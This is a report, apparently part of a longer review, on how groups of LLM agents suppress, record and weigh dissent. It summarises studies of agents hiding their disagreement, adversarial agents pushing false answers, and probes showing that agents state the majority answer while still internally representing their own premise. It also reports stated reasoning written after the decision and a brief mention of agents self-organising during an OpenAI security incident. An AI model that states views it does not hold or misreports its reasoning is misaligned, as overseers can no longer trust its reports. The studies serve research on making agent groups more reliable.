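Mansuri and colleagues also write the condition as Λ(c) = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, which is above 1 when the minority grows and below 1 when it shrinks. Λ gives the correct threshold but not the exact growth rate per round, because statements lag beliefs by one round. At c = 0.4, Λ is 1.16, but the minority grows by about 11% a round once its growth rate has settled. The table above also ignores the lag.

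Under this formula, c* would be 1 if agents never internalized what they stated, so a correct minority could recover at any withholding rate below 1. If reconsidering were no better than guessing, the minority could not recover even if every agent spoke openly. Withholding mainly harms groups that start out wrong. As long as γ is positive, a group that already agrees on the correct answer keeps it, and above c* a group can still end up right if enough of its agents start out right. The threshold also requires each agent to see at least three others, because for an agent that sees only one, a single correct statement is already a majority.

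### Testing the model on a hiring panel

To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues used hidden-profile tasks, where the facts everyone has favour a wrong answer and the group must pool its members' private facts to find the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose between three places of safety. All four know that a mudslide blocks the trails to North Hill. One also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, and the other two have facts about the tunnel to East Town. Together, the private facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

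Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to agents' failure to ask what others might know. This can happen without any pressure to conform, so a group's poor result on such a task is not in itself evidence that its members withheld disagreement.

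In Mansuri and colleagues' main task, five agents on a hiring panel compare two candidates by counting positive findings. The shared briefing has three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents privately hold one more for the weaker candidate and two more for the stronger, so they count four to three in favor of the weaker. "Informed" agents privately hold one more for the weaker candidate and four more for the stronger, so they start out favoring the stronger, five to four. The researchers varied the number of informed agents from zero to three. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could share one of its findings. The researchers used a separate prompt to get each agent's private recommendation.

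The rates are estimates from these logs. An agent has a chance to dissent when its previous private answer differs from the majority of the statements it sees. If it then states the majority's answer, the round counts as withholding. If its new private answer also matches the majority's, the round counts as internalization too. This definition of withholding is broad, since it includes agents that switched because someone showed them good evidence. Net correction is the rate at which agents facing dissent move from the wrong answer to the right one, minus the rate at which they move from right to wrong. A Bayesian method turns the counts into ranges of plausible values.

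Nine models ran under three instructions. The first told agents that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". The second added nothing, and the third told them to avoid friction and said that the team would be judged on cohesion as well as correctness. Withholding rose with the pressure to conform, and encouraging dissent increased the gain from discussion, which is the accuracy of the final majority minus that of the initial vote. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the gain fell as the withholding rate rose relative to that combination's c*.

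The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. On the third, where agents answer questions in free text, the relation was unclear. The type of task affected withholding about as much as the instructions did. Agents withheld least when each private clue ruled out an option, and most when even the crucial clue was weak compared with the shared description. Agents seem more likely to dissent when given a decisive fact than when given one more small piece of evidence.

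### Reasoning and internalization

Models that reason before they answer withheld less disagreement than the others but stayed above their thresholds under every instruction, because they internalized more. Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five models and set it to the lowest level in a sixth. This had no consistent effect on withholding. Internalization fell or stayed the same, while net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six models.

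The result suggests that better individual reasoning will not by itself make a group better at correcting its errors. Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own choice. The weaker GPT-4o-mini more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, though it made less use of that evidence. The result doesn't justify switching reasoning off in research agents, because the hiring task fixes how many agents start out right and so leaves reasoning little chance to improve their first answers. On a harder problem, switching it off could easily harm those answers more than it helps the discussion.

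### Forcing agents to conform or to speak

A correlation across settings cannot show that withholding causes the loss, so in a follow-up with four models, the researchers recorded the agents' predictions and then overrode their public statements. When the software replaced every statement with the visible majority's answer (c = 1), discussion brought almost no gain. When it published every agent's private answer instead (c = 0), the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' public and private answers already matched.

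This is good evidence that silencing dissent does harm, but it also limits how much withholding can explain. In most of the rounds counted as withholding for the reasoning models, the agent's private answer had also moved to the majority's, usually when the shared evidence favored the majority. Honest reporting would not have restored dissent in those rounds, because the agent no longer disagreed.

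The model also leaves out the exchange of evidence. Groups that started wrong recovered more often than it predicts, and they recovered when private findings became part of the shared evidence. The model allows only two answers, which Mansuri and colleagues describe as the worst case because every error then supports the same wrong answer. The tests used short discussions among copies of one language model. The private answer is only what an agent writes when its prompt promises confidentiality. The researchers treat it as a measurable stand-in for belief and do not claim that it shows what a language model believes.

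### When private answers change more than public ones

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse of withholding disagreement. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and in some groups one or three of them were adversaries that kept repeating the same false answer. The share of ordinary agents that ended up giving the false answer in private was 0.6% without adversaries, 44.8% with one, and 60.5% with three.

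In groups with three adversaries, the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in public in only 19.7%. Agents that had privately switched mostly hedged or ignored the claim when they spoke. Someone who read only the transcript would have greatly underestimated the effect on the group. When the researchers asked the agents for their own view, 86.4% of the false answers remained, so the agents were not simply reporting what the group had discussed.

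These results may differ from the earlier ones because the set-ups differed. YS and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave agents a view to defend and a social reason to hide it. Huang and colleagues gave them neither, and in a free conversation an agent can avoid stating any answer. The false claim also came from a minority. In Mansuri and colleagues' terms, dissent made agents reconsider but moved many of them to the wrong answer. A rule that gives every dissenter more influence could therefore help an adversary as much as it helps an agent that is right.

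Agents that still gave the true answer in private rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns. Among agents that had the true answer and spoke first in a round, 1.8% of those that corrected the claim then gave the false answer in private, compared with 27.8% of those that endorsed it. This fits the idea that agents come to believe what they say, but the researchers did not control what each agent said, and agents that were already wavering may have been more likely to endorse the claim.

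Being in a larger group gave agents little protection against being misled. On the same questions, one adversary misled 45.6% of agents that faced it alone and 39.3% of the ordinary agents in groups of ten, a difference that was not statistically significant. Knowing the facts did not reliably protect agents either. Two of the models knew the same 85% of facts on one set of questions, but with three adversaries present, agents built on one model abandoned 25% of those facts and agents built on the other abandoned 80%.

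### What agreement after a debate is worth

Agents also change their answers for reasons unrelated to their peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and then reconsider the ones on which they disagreed. Agents that saw no other answers changed their own 37% of the time. Of the answers that agents kept under that condition, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the agent could see the others' choices.

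Of those 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, so conformity helped slightly more often than it harmed. Agents also change their answers when they reconsider alone, so a study that counts every change as conformity will overestimate it. How often they do this depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. For GPT-4o, reading the others' reasoning produced the same majority-vote accuracy as reconsidering alone, 77.35%, but used 57% more tokens.

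In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with three small models. Each debate was between three copies of the same model. After three rounds, debate was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. But all three debaters agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds did.

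The researchers also estimated how many independent opinions a group represents. If k is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right, three agents represent 3 / (1 + 2k) independent opinions. This equals three when their errors are unrelated and one when they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, three agents represented between 1.02 and 1.07 independent opinions after twelve rounds of debate, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. A shared record that gives extra weight to a finding because three agents agreed on it after a long debate would be counting roughly one opinion three times.

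The explanation an agent gives for changing its mind may be unreliable too. Batra and colleagues made agents answer after reading their peers' messages but before writing any reasoning. Among those that went on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 13% to 35% for agents that reconsidered alone. So in many cases, the reasoning in the transcript came after the decision. The models tested had only 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

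### The premise inside an agent that yields

A private answer may be as sensitive to the prompt as a public one, because the model still writes it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked instead at the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

Ni and Zou asked agents questions with an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, for instance, a model has to get from the building to Spain, although nobody mentions Spain. An agent first answered such a question correctly. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Ni and Zou tested whether the agent's internal activity still represented the original premise (here, Spain) as it began the second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity in the middle of a model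 into the words the model is poised to produce.

The score in the table is the share of readings in which the premise ranked among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated place. A score of zero means the premise ranked there no more often than the unrelated place did.

| Model | Gave in to three peers | Score when agents gave in | Gave in with first answer hidden | Score with first answer hidden |
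|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still clearly represented the original premise. But their first answer was still in the context window, so they could have worked backwards from "Madrid" to "Spain". Ni and Zou therefore repeated the test with the first answer hidden, and again with agents that had never given one. The premise was then present in all four models, so an agent can work it out from the question while stating the majority's answer. Hiding the first answer also changed how often agents gave in, most of all for Qwen3.5-4B. Whether a system shows agents their earlier answers may therefore strongly affect how much they agree.

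In another control, a coordinator ordered the agents to report a particular answer whatever they believed. The score then dropped to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other models, so a low score is weak evidence that an agent has changed its mind. A high score doesn't prove belief either, because a model can represent a premise without believing it.

Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the premise in agents that had given in, to test whether it could still affect the answer. At the most effective setting, which they picked afterwards, the original answer came back in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Strengthening an unrelated place brought it back in 8% and 9% of cases, respectively. The intervention had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

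These readings do not yet offer a better way to reach decisions. In the first round of free debates between copies of a model, a vote on the agents' internal readings was slightly less accurate than a vote on their stated answers (71% against 76% with Qwen3.5-4B, for example). The readings might still help a monitor notice that a group agrees less than it appears to. The evidence covers only simple facts that the models knew well, and nobody has shown that the method works on a disputed research question.

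### Facts lost on the way to consensus

A group that converges can also lose the facts that would support a different conclusion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DelibTrace, a framework for tracking individual facts through a discussion. A language model splits the background of a moral dilemma or news story into short factual statements and marks a statement as critical if omitting it could change the verdict. Each agent receives some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After every round, a language model checks which facts still appear in the agents' responses.

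Before the discussion, nearly every critical fact appeared in at least one agent's response. After three rounds, about 22% to 72% of them no longer appeared in any response, depending on the model, the topic and which agents could read one another. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed news stories and could all read one another's responses, the group lost 67.8% of the critical facts. When they went through three rounds without seeing one another's responses, it lost 19.2%, so most of the loss came from the interaction.

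A fact counts as lost when no agent repeats it, even if an agent could have recalled it on request. This test is reasonable for institutional memory, because a society that stores only final responses would not have the fact either. The facts that survived were more general than the ones that disappeared.

The agents' positions converged as the facts disappeared. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and topic, the group's final majority matched the answer the same model gave without discussion. Two unrelated yes-or-no answers would match about half the time, so discussion seems to have pulled groups towards the model's usual view, whatever positions the agents started from.

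Wan and colleagues then asked GPT-5 whether the facts that survived anywhere in the group still gave a fair picture of the issue. It judged the picture misleading in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. Groups also got 19.2% of a set of clearer moral cases wrong, although a single agent with all the facts had judged those cases correctly. Some of those errors may come from the set-up rather than from lost facts, because the agents in the groups started with incomplete information and an assigned position.

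Mixing different models slowed the loss of facts but did not stop it. Prompts that told agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but had little effect on how many facts survived. An agent may therefore keep objecting after the discussion has dropped the facts that support its objection.

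## Keeping dissent on record and giving it influence

Suppose the fifth reviewer in the supplement project does object that the dose was too low to settle the question, and the other four outvote it. If the society records only the decision, later agents won't know that anyone objected. To benefit from disagreement, a society has to get some agents to disagree, record their objections, and let those objections change later decisions. A mechanism that does one of these well may not help with the others.

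| Task | Mechanisms | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Producing disagreement | Different models, separate first answers, assigned critics | The agents share a blind spot, or the critic objects to everything |
| Recording it | Dissent logs, minority statements, reports of who took which side | No agent ever goes back to the record |
| Giving it influence | Weighted votes, rules for overturning a majority, conditions for stopping a project | A wrong objection gains as much power as a right one |

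Mansuri and colleagues' withholding threshold concerns whether a correct minority can win the argument during the discussion. A record of its dissent gives the minority another chance later, when new evidence has come in.

### Different models for different viewpoints

According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), most debate systems run every agent on the same model and create variety by assigning roles or stances. Few studies test which kind of variety helps.

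*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested whether using different models adds anything to using different roles. Three agents each defended one policy option, criticised the other two and replied to criticism. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator's prompt gave it a value to judge by, such as security, efficiency or simplicity. In some debates every agent ran on one model, Mistral-7B, and in others the seven evaluators ran on seven different models of similar size.

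| Topic | Models | Debates | Concentration of first choices | Average votes for the top option (of 7) | Most frequent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | One | 25 | 70.9% | 5.6 | Intensive family support (25) |
| Child welfare | Seven | 35 | 46.1% | 4.5 | Intensive family support (32) |
| Housing | One | 25 | 46.0% | 4.5 | Public housing (23) |
| Housing | Seven | 35 | 22.9% | 3.4 | Rent control (15) |

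Concentration is 0% when the votes split evenly and 100% when all seven evaluators agree. The effect sizes were 0.58 for child welfare and 0.50 for housing. A randomly picked one-model debate therefore has a more concentrated vote than a randomly picked seven-model debate about 79% of the time for child welfare and 75% for housing, counting ties as half.

These are large effects, but Mistral-7B was the only model that Sela tested alone, and another might have produced more varied votes. Some of the disagreement also came from evaluators that strayed from their roles. Of the three assigned to argue for security, one often argued about performance instead. In pairings of values that ought to clash, such as security and risk tolerance, Sela found that both sides argued faithfully from their assigned values only 55% of the time for child welfare and 45% for housing.

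Sela also reports three failed attempts to let evaluators reconsider. When they read critiques from all the others, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. When they read only the critique from an evaluator with opposing values, they often gave up their position. When they reread their own reasoning, none changed its vote in ten runs. Models of this size either kept a position or dropped it, and showed no sign of weighing an argument and rejecting it.

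The evaluators in the main experiment never talked to one another, so the results show that different models start further apart, but not whether they would stay apart after talking. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested open debate in teams of ten small agents, five on each of two models. By the third round, 65% to 85% of the agents gave the most common answer among their peers, similar to the rate in single-model teams. In one team, the share of difficult exam questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 75% to 65% during debate, but rose to 81% when the agents reconsidered alone. These are preliminary results from single runs on 100 questions per task.

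Debate can also narrow creative work. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), groups of models from different families produced better but less varied work when they debated than when they only voted. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports that using different personas and using different models each improved the results of debate, even with large models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It therefore makes sense to use different models and have each agent commit to an answer before it reads the others'.

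Sela suggests that mixing models works better for policy questions because there is no correct answer for the models to converge on. A research society faces both kinds of question. Whether a trial included enough animals has a correct answer, while choosing between two promising projects is closer to Sela's policy debates.

### Whether an assigned critic can replace a real dissenter

A designer can also tell one agent to object. The Catholic Church adopted a similar practice in 1587, when it began to have a "devil's advocate" argue against each candidate for sainthood.

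Research on human groups suggests that an assigned critic is better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe similar results for groups. Dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan, helped too.

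A real dissenter seems to be even better than a devil's advocate. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment in which participants discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All the messages they received were scripted. Two supposed colleagues agreed with the participant that compensation should be low, while a third argued for a high sum. The third person's arguments were the same for everyone, but some participants believed they were that person's own opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants who believed the dissent was real considered both sides, while those who believed they faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original view.

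Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested three kinds of devil's advocate in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the position, people came up with fewer and less creative solutions than they did with a dissenter whom nobody had asked to object.

Another experiment, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), studied 201 managers and employees in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement among members did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) also found that devil's advocacy reduces this bias, but less than real disagreement does.

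It is unclear how much of this applies to agents. Nemeth attributes the effect to people engaging less with someone who is playing a part, because they cannot change that person's mind. If so, the effect depends on listeners knowing that the critic is playing a part, and a designer can withhold this from the other agents. The experiment would be easy to repeat with agents, using the same script and changing only whether the critic is labelled as playing a role.

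AI agents may also make better devil's advocates than people do. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews evidence that human devil's advocates argue weakly for views they do not hold and may become disliked or isolated. It also cites a study in which an AI devil's advocate improved human teams' risk predictions under some conditions.

But an assigned critic needs access to the original files, because a critic that saw only the note "supplements tested, no effect" might question the number of animals and never ask about the dose. If the agents' separate first answers already differ, the society can ask an agent that actually disagrees to make the case.

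### Writing the objection down

A dissent log records the objections that agents raise before a decision, so that somebody can later check them against the outcome. Some systems detect dissent automatically. In *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), several AI jurors score another agent's work from 0 to 10, and the median becomes the result. If three jurors give 8, 8 and 3, the median is 8, which hides the low score. The system therefore also reports a confidence value (0.5 in this example), calculated as one minus a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. It logs a dissent when a juror scores well below the median, but not when a juror scores well above it.

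*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes that if a debate fails to converge, it should end in a "no-consensus" report instead of a weak collective answer. The report would show which side each agent took and how its position changed from round to round.

Each agent's first answer is worth keeping too, since Ni and Zou found that seeing it again can change how readily an agent gives in. The facts behind an objection are also worth keeping. To preserve them, Wan and colleagues suggest shared ledgers of evidence, explicit tracking of caveats, and checks before a group declares a consensus.

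The dissenting agent should probably write its own entry, because a curator like Wang's would not find an unstated objection in the files.

*Living constitutions* (2026) goes further and proposes giving minority views the same standing as the main text in the written principles that govern AI models. When people still disagree about a principle after informed discussion, the document would contain a main version and one or more minority versions, each a candidate for the next revision. If the same group is always in the minority, readers can see this and ask why. A research society could treat disputed findings in a similar way, though an agent would have to read the different versions and decide which to act on.

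### When a minority should prevail

A recorded objection still needs a rule that gives it some effect. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested several such rules. Three agents running on models from different companies answered 1,754 questions separately and then debated for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, about one in four.

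| Rule for split votes | Majority answers overturned correctly | Overturned wrongly | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| A trained classifier decides | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

The loss from always following the minority may be smaller than it looks in the table, because both sides can be wrong when a question has several possible answers. But a lone dissenter is clearly not right often enough to be followed by default. GPT-4o also did more harm than good as a judge, which He and colleagues attribute to blind spots it shares with the debaters.

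The classifier is a small statistical model, not a language model. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how many endorsements each side received, whether the minority kept its position, and whether agents switched without giving a reason. It did best on arithmetic problems, where all 11 of its interventions were right, probably because a new calculation or a clear error is easy to recognise. It intervened only once on questions about ambiguous pronouns. The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each of the six sets of questions using the same results they report, which makes the gain look larger. With one cut-off for all six, the gain was at most 1.1 points.

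The classifier had to learn from past disagreements whose correct answers were known. A dissent log could supply such examples in a research society, as long as someone also records how each dispute turned out.

Sela tried giving better-argued votes more weight. Without seeing an evaluator's ranking, Claude Sonnet 4 rated how faithfully the evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value, and the system multiplied the evaluator's ranking points by this rating. For child welfare, the concentration of the vote fell from 46.1% to 40.8%. For housing it rose from 22.9% to 26.6%, because the two values with the most faithful reasoning both tended to favour deregulation. The weighting changed which housing option won on points in 19 of 35 debates. A rule that rewards good reasoning can therefore strengthen or weaken a minority, depending on which agents reason well. Sela recommends reporting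 the result with and without the weights.

An objection can also affect a decision without overturning it. For example, the four reviewers could close the supplement project on the condition that it reopens if anyone finds an effect at a higher dose.

### Fifty simulated years with a Red Team

Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, combined a standing critic, a dissent log and a file of lessons in one simulated company. The company has to reinvent itself in nine eras between 1990 and 2040. Its goal is to become the most important company that each era could produce, even if this means closing its current business. Each era has five steps:

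1. A judge writes a briefing that contains only facts from before the era begins.
2. Three departments, for research, product and market, each write a memo with two proposals. After the first era, every memo must cite or dispute a lesson from the Playbook, the company's file of lessons.
3. A Red Team, whose role is to find faults, attacks each proposal.
4. The board decides what the company will become, which part of the technology it will build and what it will drop. It also logs dissent.
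5. The judge describes what happened, scores the decision and adds lessons to the Playbook.

The judge compares the decision in each of the six eras that start between 1990 and 2020 with history, and the decision in the 2026 era with the current market. The eras that start in 2032 and 2040 are forecasts with no known outcome. In the historical eras, the judge gives up to ten points each for recognising the coming shift, timing, the choice of what to build, willingness to change, and avoiding hindsight. Ghosh ran the simulation four times, once with Claude Opus 5.5 and three times with Luna 6.

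In all 24 historical eras, the company scored higher for recognising the coming shift than for choosing what to build, by an average of 1.9 points. In the first run, a 1990 memo identified hypertext and an index across networks, but the board chose to build an email gateway. In 1996 the company kept click-based search ranking as a research project, then dropped it in 1998. Boards usually chose something close to what the company already had, as human firms often do. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because the company can name the right technology in any of six proposals, but the board has to choose one.

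The fourth run had the strictest critic. Its Red Team set numerical conditions in every era, such as stopping a project if fewer than three of ten support managers confirmed that a problem kept recurring. The board adopted all of these conditions. The company spent fifty simulated years on manual pilot projects and never built a product, yet it had the highest average score.

| Run | Average published score (of 100) | Avoiding hindsight (of 10) | Score from the other four marks (of 80) | Main subject of the lessons | Changes of identity (of 8) |
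|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 6.0 | 51.7 | Technology and market structure | 8 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 5.2 | 54.0 | Market structure and buyers | 8 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 5.2 | 52.0 | Buyers, regulated work and evidence | 8 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 7.3 | 51.3 | How to validate an idea | 3 |

The scores cover the historical eras, and the changes of identity cover all nine. Without the marks for avoiding hindsight, the fourth company drops from first place to last, although the differences are small. A company that makes few claims about the future has few chances to reveal that it knows what happened. None of the scales measures commercial success.

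The content of memory also correlated with how often the companies changed course. The three with lessons about markets and buyers took on a new identity in every era, while the one with lessons about validation changed only three times. Ghosh concludes that the content of memory set each company's character. But the company with validation lessons also had the strict Red Team, and this critic may have caused both the focus on validation and the smaller number of changes. Separating the two effects would require runs that pair a strict critic with market lessons and a less strict critic with validation lessons.

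It is also unclear whether the companies learned anything. Scores rose from earlier to later eras in every run, as one would expect if the Playbook helped. But eras with higher scores tended to have lower marks for avoiding hindsight (a correlation of −0.58 within runs). Language models know more about recent technology, so they may have remembered more of the answers in later eras. A briefing can also reveal the answer through what it includes. The 1990 briefing in the fourth run highlighted a 1989 proposal for hypertext at the physics laboratory CERN. The proposal was public at the time, but few people would have singled it out.

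The runs were not independent either. The later ones probably had access to the files from the first, and the second reused the first run's company names and ideas for the first four eras. Within each run, the same model played the company and the judge. A human operator wrote one board decision during a service outage. The 24 out of 24 result is therefore a consistent pattern in how these models acted and scored themselves, but it is much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would be. Ghosh proposes a better test with invented histories, events from after the model's training data ends, a separate judge, and versions without the Red Team or the Playbook.

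### What a strict critic costs

The fourth company shows how a critic can halt work if every objection becomes a condition for proceeding. Ghosh advises designers to weigh the harm from inaction as well as from error when they set a critic's powers. In human groups, the method of dissent affects the delay. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared 25 groups on a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan than those using dialectical inquiry.

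Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much time it might save. An hour-long review before a 15-hour experiment, like those in Amazon's System A, saves time overall if it prevents more than one wasted experiment in 15. A six-minute experiment would be quicker to run than to review. Amazon's Criticizer kept delays down by intervening only when progress had stalled, but such a critic would not catch a serious flaw in the first experiment.

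### Scoring right and wrong objections

The first company in *Frontier Autolab* logged dissent at every board meeting. Its final summary lists objections that proved right in each of the first eight eras, most often from whoever asked who holds the money or bears the loss. The summary does not count the objections that proved wrong, so it can't show how reliable the dissent was. If a board heard ten unrelated objections in each era and each had only a 30% chance of being right, there would still be about an 80% chance that all eight eras contained at least one correct objection. The eighth era also begins in 2032, so its objections could be judged right only against the judge's own forecast.

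Ghosh proposes measuring accuracy over all logged dissents. For this to work, each entry needs a prediction that can turn out to be false. The following entry is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Close the supplement project |
| Objection | The trial used only a low dose |
| Predicted consequence | At four times the dose, treated animals will live at least 5% longer |
| Review date | 1 June |
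| Result at review | Right, wrong or untested |

The agent has to write the prediction before the decision. Otherwise, whoever reviews the log can read a vague warning as a correct forecast. The reviewer should also be independent of the board, so that nobody evaluates their own decision.

In another invented example, a society approves 20 projects, six of which later fail. Critic A objects to all 20, and Critic B objects to five.

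| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Right objections | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong objections | 14 | 2 |
| Share of objections that were right | 30% | 60% |
| Failures with no objection | 0 | 3 |
| Average score per objection | −0.05 | +0.40 |

If the society counted only correct objections, A would look twice as good as B. But 30% of all projects failed, so A's objections don't help predict which ones will fail. The projects B objected to failed twice as often as average. With only five objections, B's result could easily be luck, so the society would need a longer record before giving B's objections more weight.

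The last row uses a scoring rule from *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026). A critic gains 1 point for a valid critique, loses 0.5 for one that the other side rebuts, and gets nothing if the dispute is unresolved. Under this rule, a critic has a positive score if more than a third of its settled objections are right. In the original system, an adjudicator awards the points during the debate, but in a dissent log they would be awarded once the outcome is known. An average score also rewards a critic that objects only when it is nearly certain, so the log should count the failures the critic missed too.

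Penalties for wrong objections may make agents keep quiet, which would raise the withholding rate. Nemeth also argues that real dissent makes people think more broadly even when the dissenter is wrong. It is therefore better to use the scores to decide how soon to test an objection than to decide which agents may object.

Untested objections are the hardest entries to score. If the society closes the supplement project, nobody runs the higher dose, and the objection stays untested however good it was. If the society accepts an objection and cancels a project, nobody learns whether that project would have failed. The society can then use the log to measure accuracy only on the disputes that somebody happened to settle, which may not be typical. To correct for this, it would have to test some objections that lost the vote, ideally chosen at random.

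## How research work and computing budgets are divided

Testing an objection that lost the vote uses computing time that another project could have had. A society of research agents constantly faces such choices because its agents can propose far more experiments than it can run. Tomašev and colleagues expect the imbalance to grow, because the cost of producing another hypothesis is falling towards zero while in many fields the cost of testing it is not. For example, AI systems can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but somebody still has to make the promising ones in a laboratory. The inflation-adjusted cost of each newly approved drug roughly doubles every nine years.

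Research budgets are hard to divide because nobody knows in advance which questions will produce useful results, and because agents tend to propose similar work. In a twelve-week experiment on the research platform alphaXiv that ended in November 2026, 936 agents worked in 35 labs. Humans chose the broad themes and set the budgets, and the agents chose the specific questions. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of recent human preprints. Agents without human direction concentrated on small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and slight variations on existing benchmarks.

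The fixed budgets may explain part of this, since small models take little compute to test. The gap was also much narrower when two AI judges rated the papers. They gave the agents 7.05 out of 10 for novelty and the humans 7.45, according to the Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The agents scored well above the humans for experimental rigour, with 9.02 against 7.00.

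### Where planners, swarms and markets struggle

Planners have to pick the promising questions in advance. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) add in *AutoScientists* that systems with a central planner and fixed objectives have difficulty exploring several directions at once, adapting as evidence comes in, and keeping track of failed directions. The paper proposes a decentralised team instead.

These objections are much weaker when someone has already chosen the question and a computer can check the answer. In September 2026 about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. On a smaller scale, the start-up Autoscience runs 100 independent systems on the same goal and keeps the best result. Its chief executive says in R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous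 AI research lab* that this works much better than a single attempt. Duplicated effort matters less in such cases because a score shows which attempt to keep.

Swarms can do useful work on open questions too. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. A swarm has no procedure for deciding which of these results should get more computing power or human attention.

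Agents may organise themselves without being told to, as those in OpenAI's July 2026 security incident did when they began dividing up work. In one experiment in *The Station* (2025), agents with no research objectives developed their own division of labour, but also collective delusions.

A market would let agents bid for work. Asaria and colleagues point to experiments in which bidding among language models rewarded speed over quality and invited collusion. Bidding suits tasks that the buyer can specify, such as rerunning a program three times for less than $200, better than it suits open questions. The lowest bid to "find out why this method works" may come from the agent that plans to do the least work.

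### One funding cycle in Research City

Research City's solution is modelled on science funding. Transformer Lab, a Toronto start-up, developed the system. Research City's projects run on the company's own research system, Primus, which Hemmadi (2026) says can produce an academic-style paper from a single question. The published evidence about Research City therefore comes from a company testing its own product.

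The agents that compete for funding are called principal investigators. Each has a lasting identity and a record of its past work, and belongs to a lab with a short mandate. The city has one pool of credit, counted in dollars of computing. Experiments use most of it, while proposals and reviews use little.

In an invented example, the city wants to know what existing trials show about food supplements and lifespan. The human governor issues a call with a brief, a $6,000 budget and a three-week time limit, and chooses which labs will receive the call. The $6,000 leaves the pool immediately, so no other call can use it.

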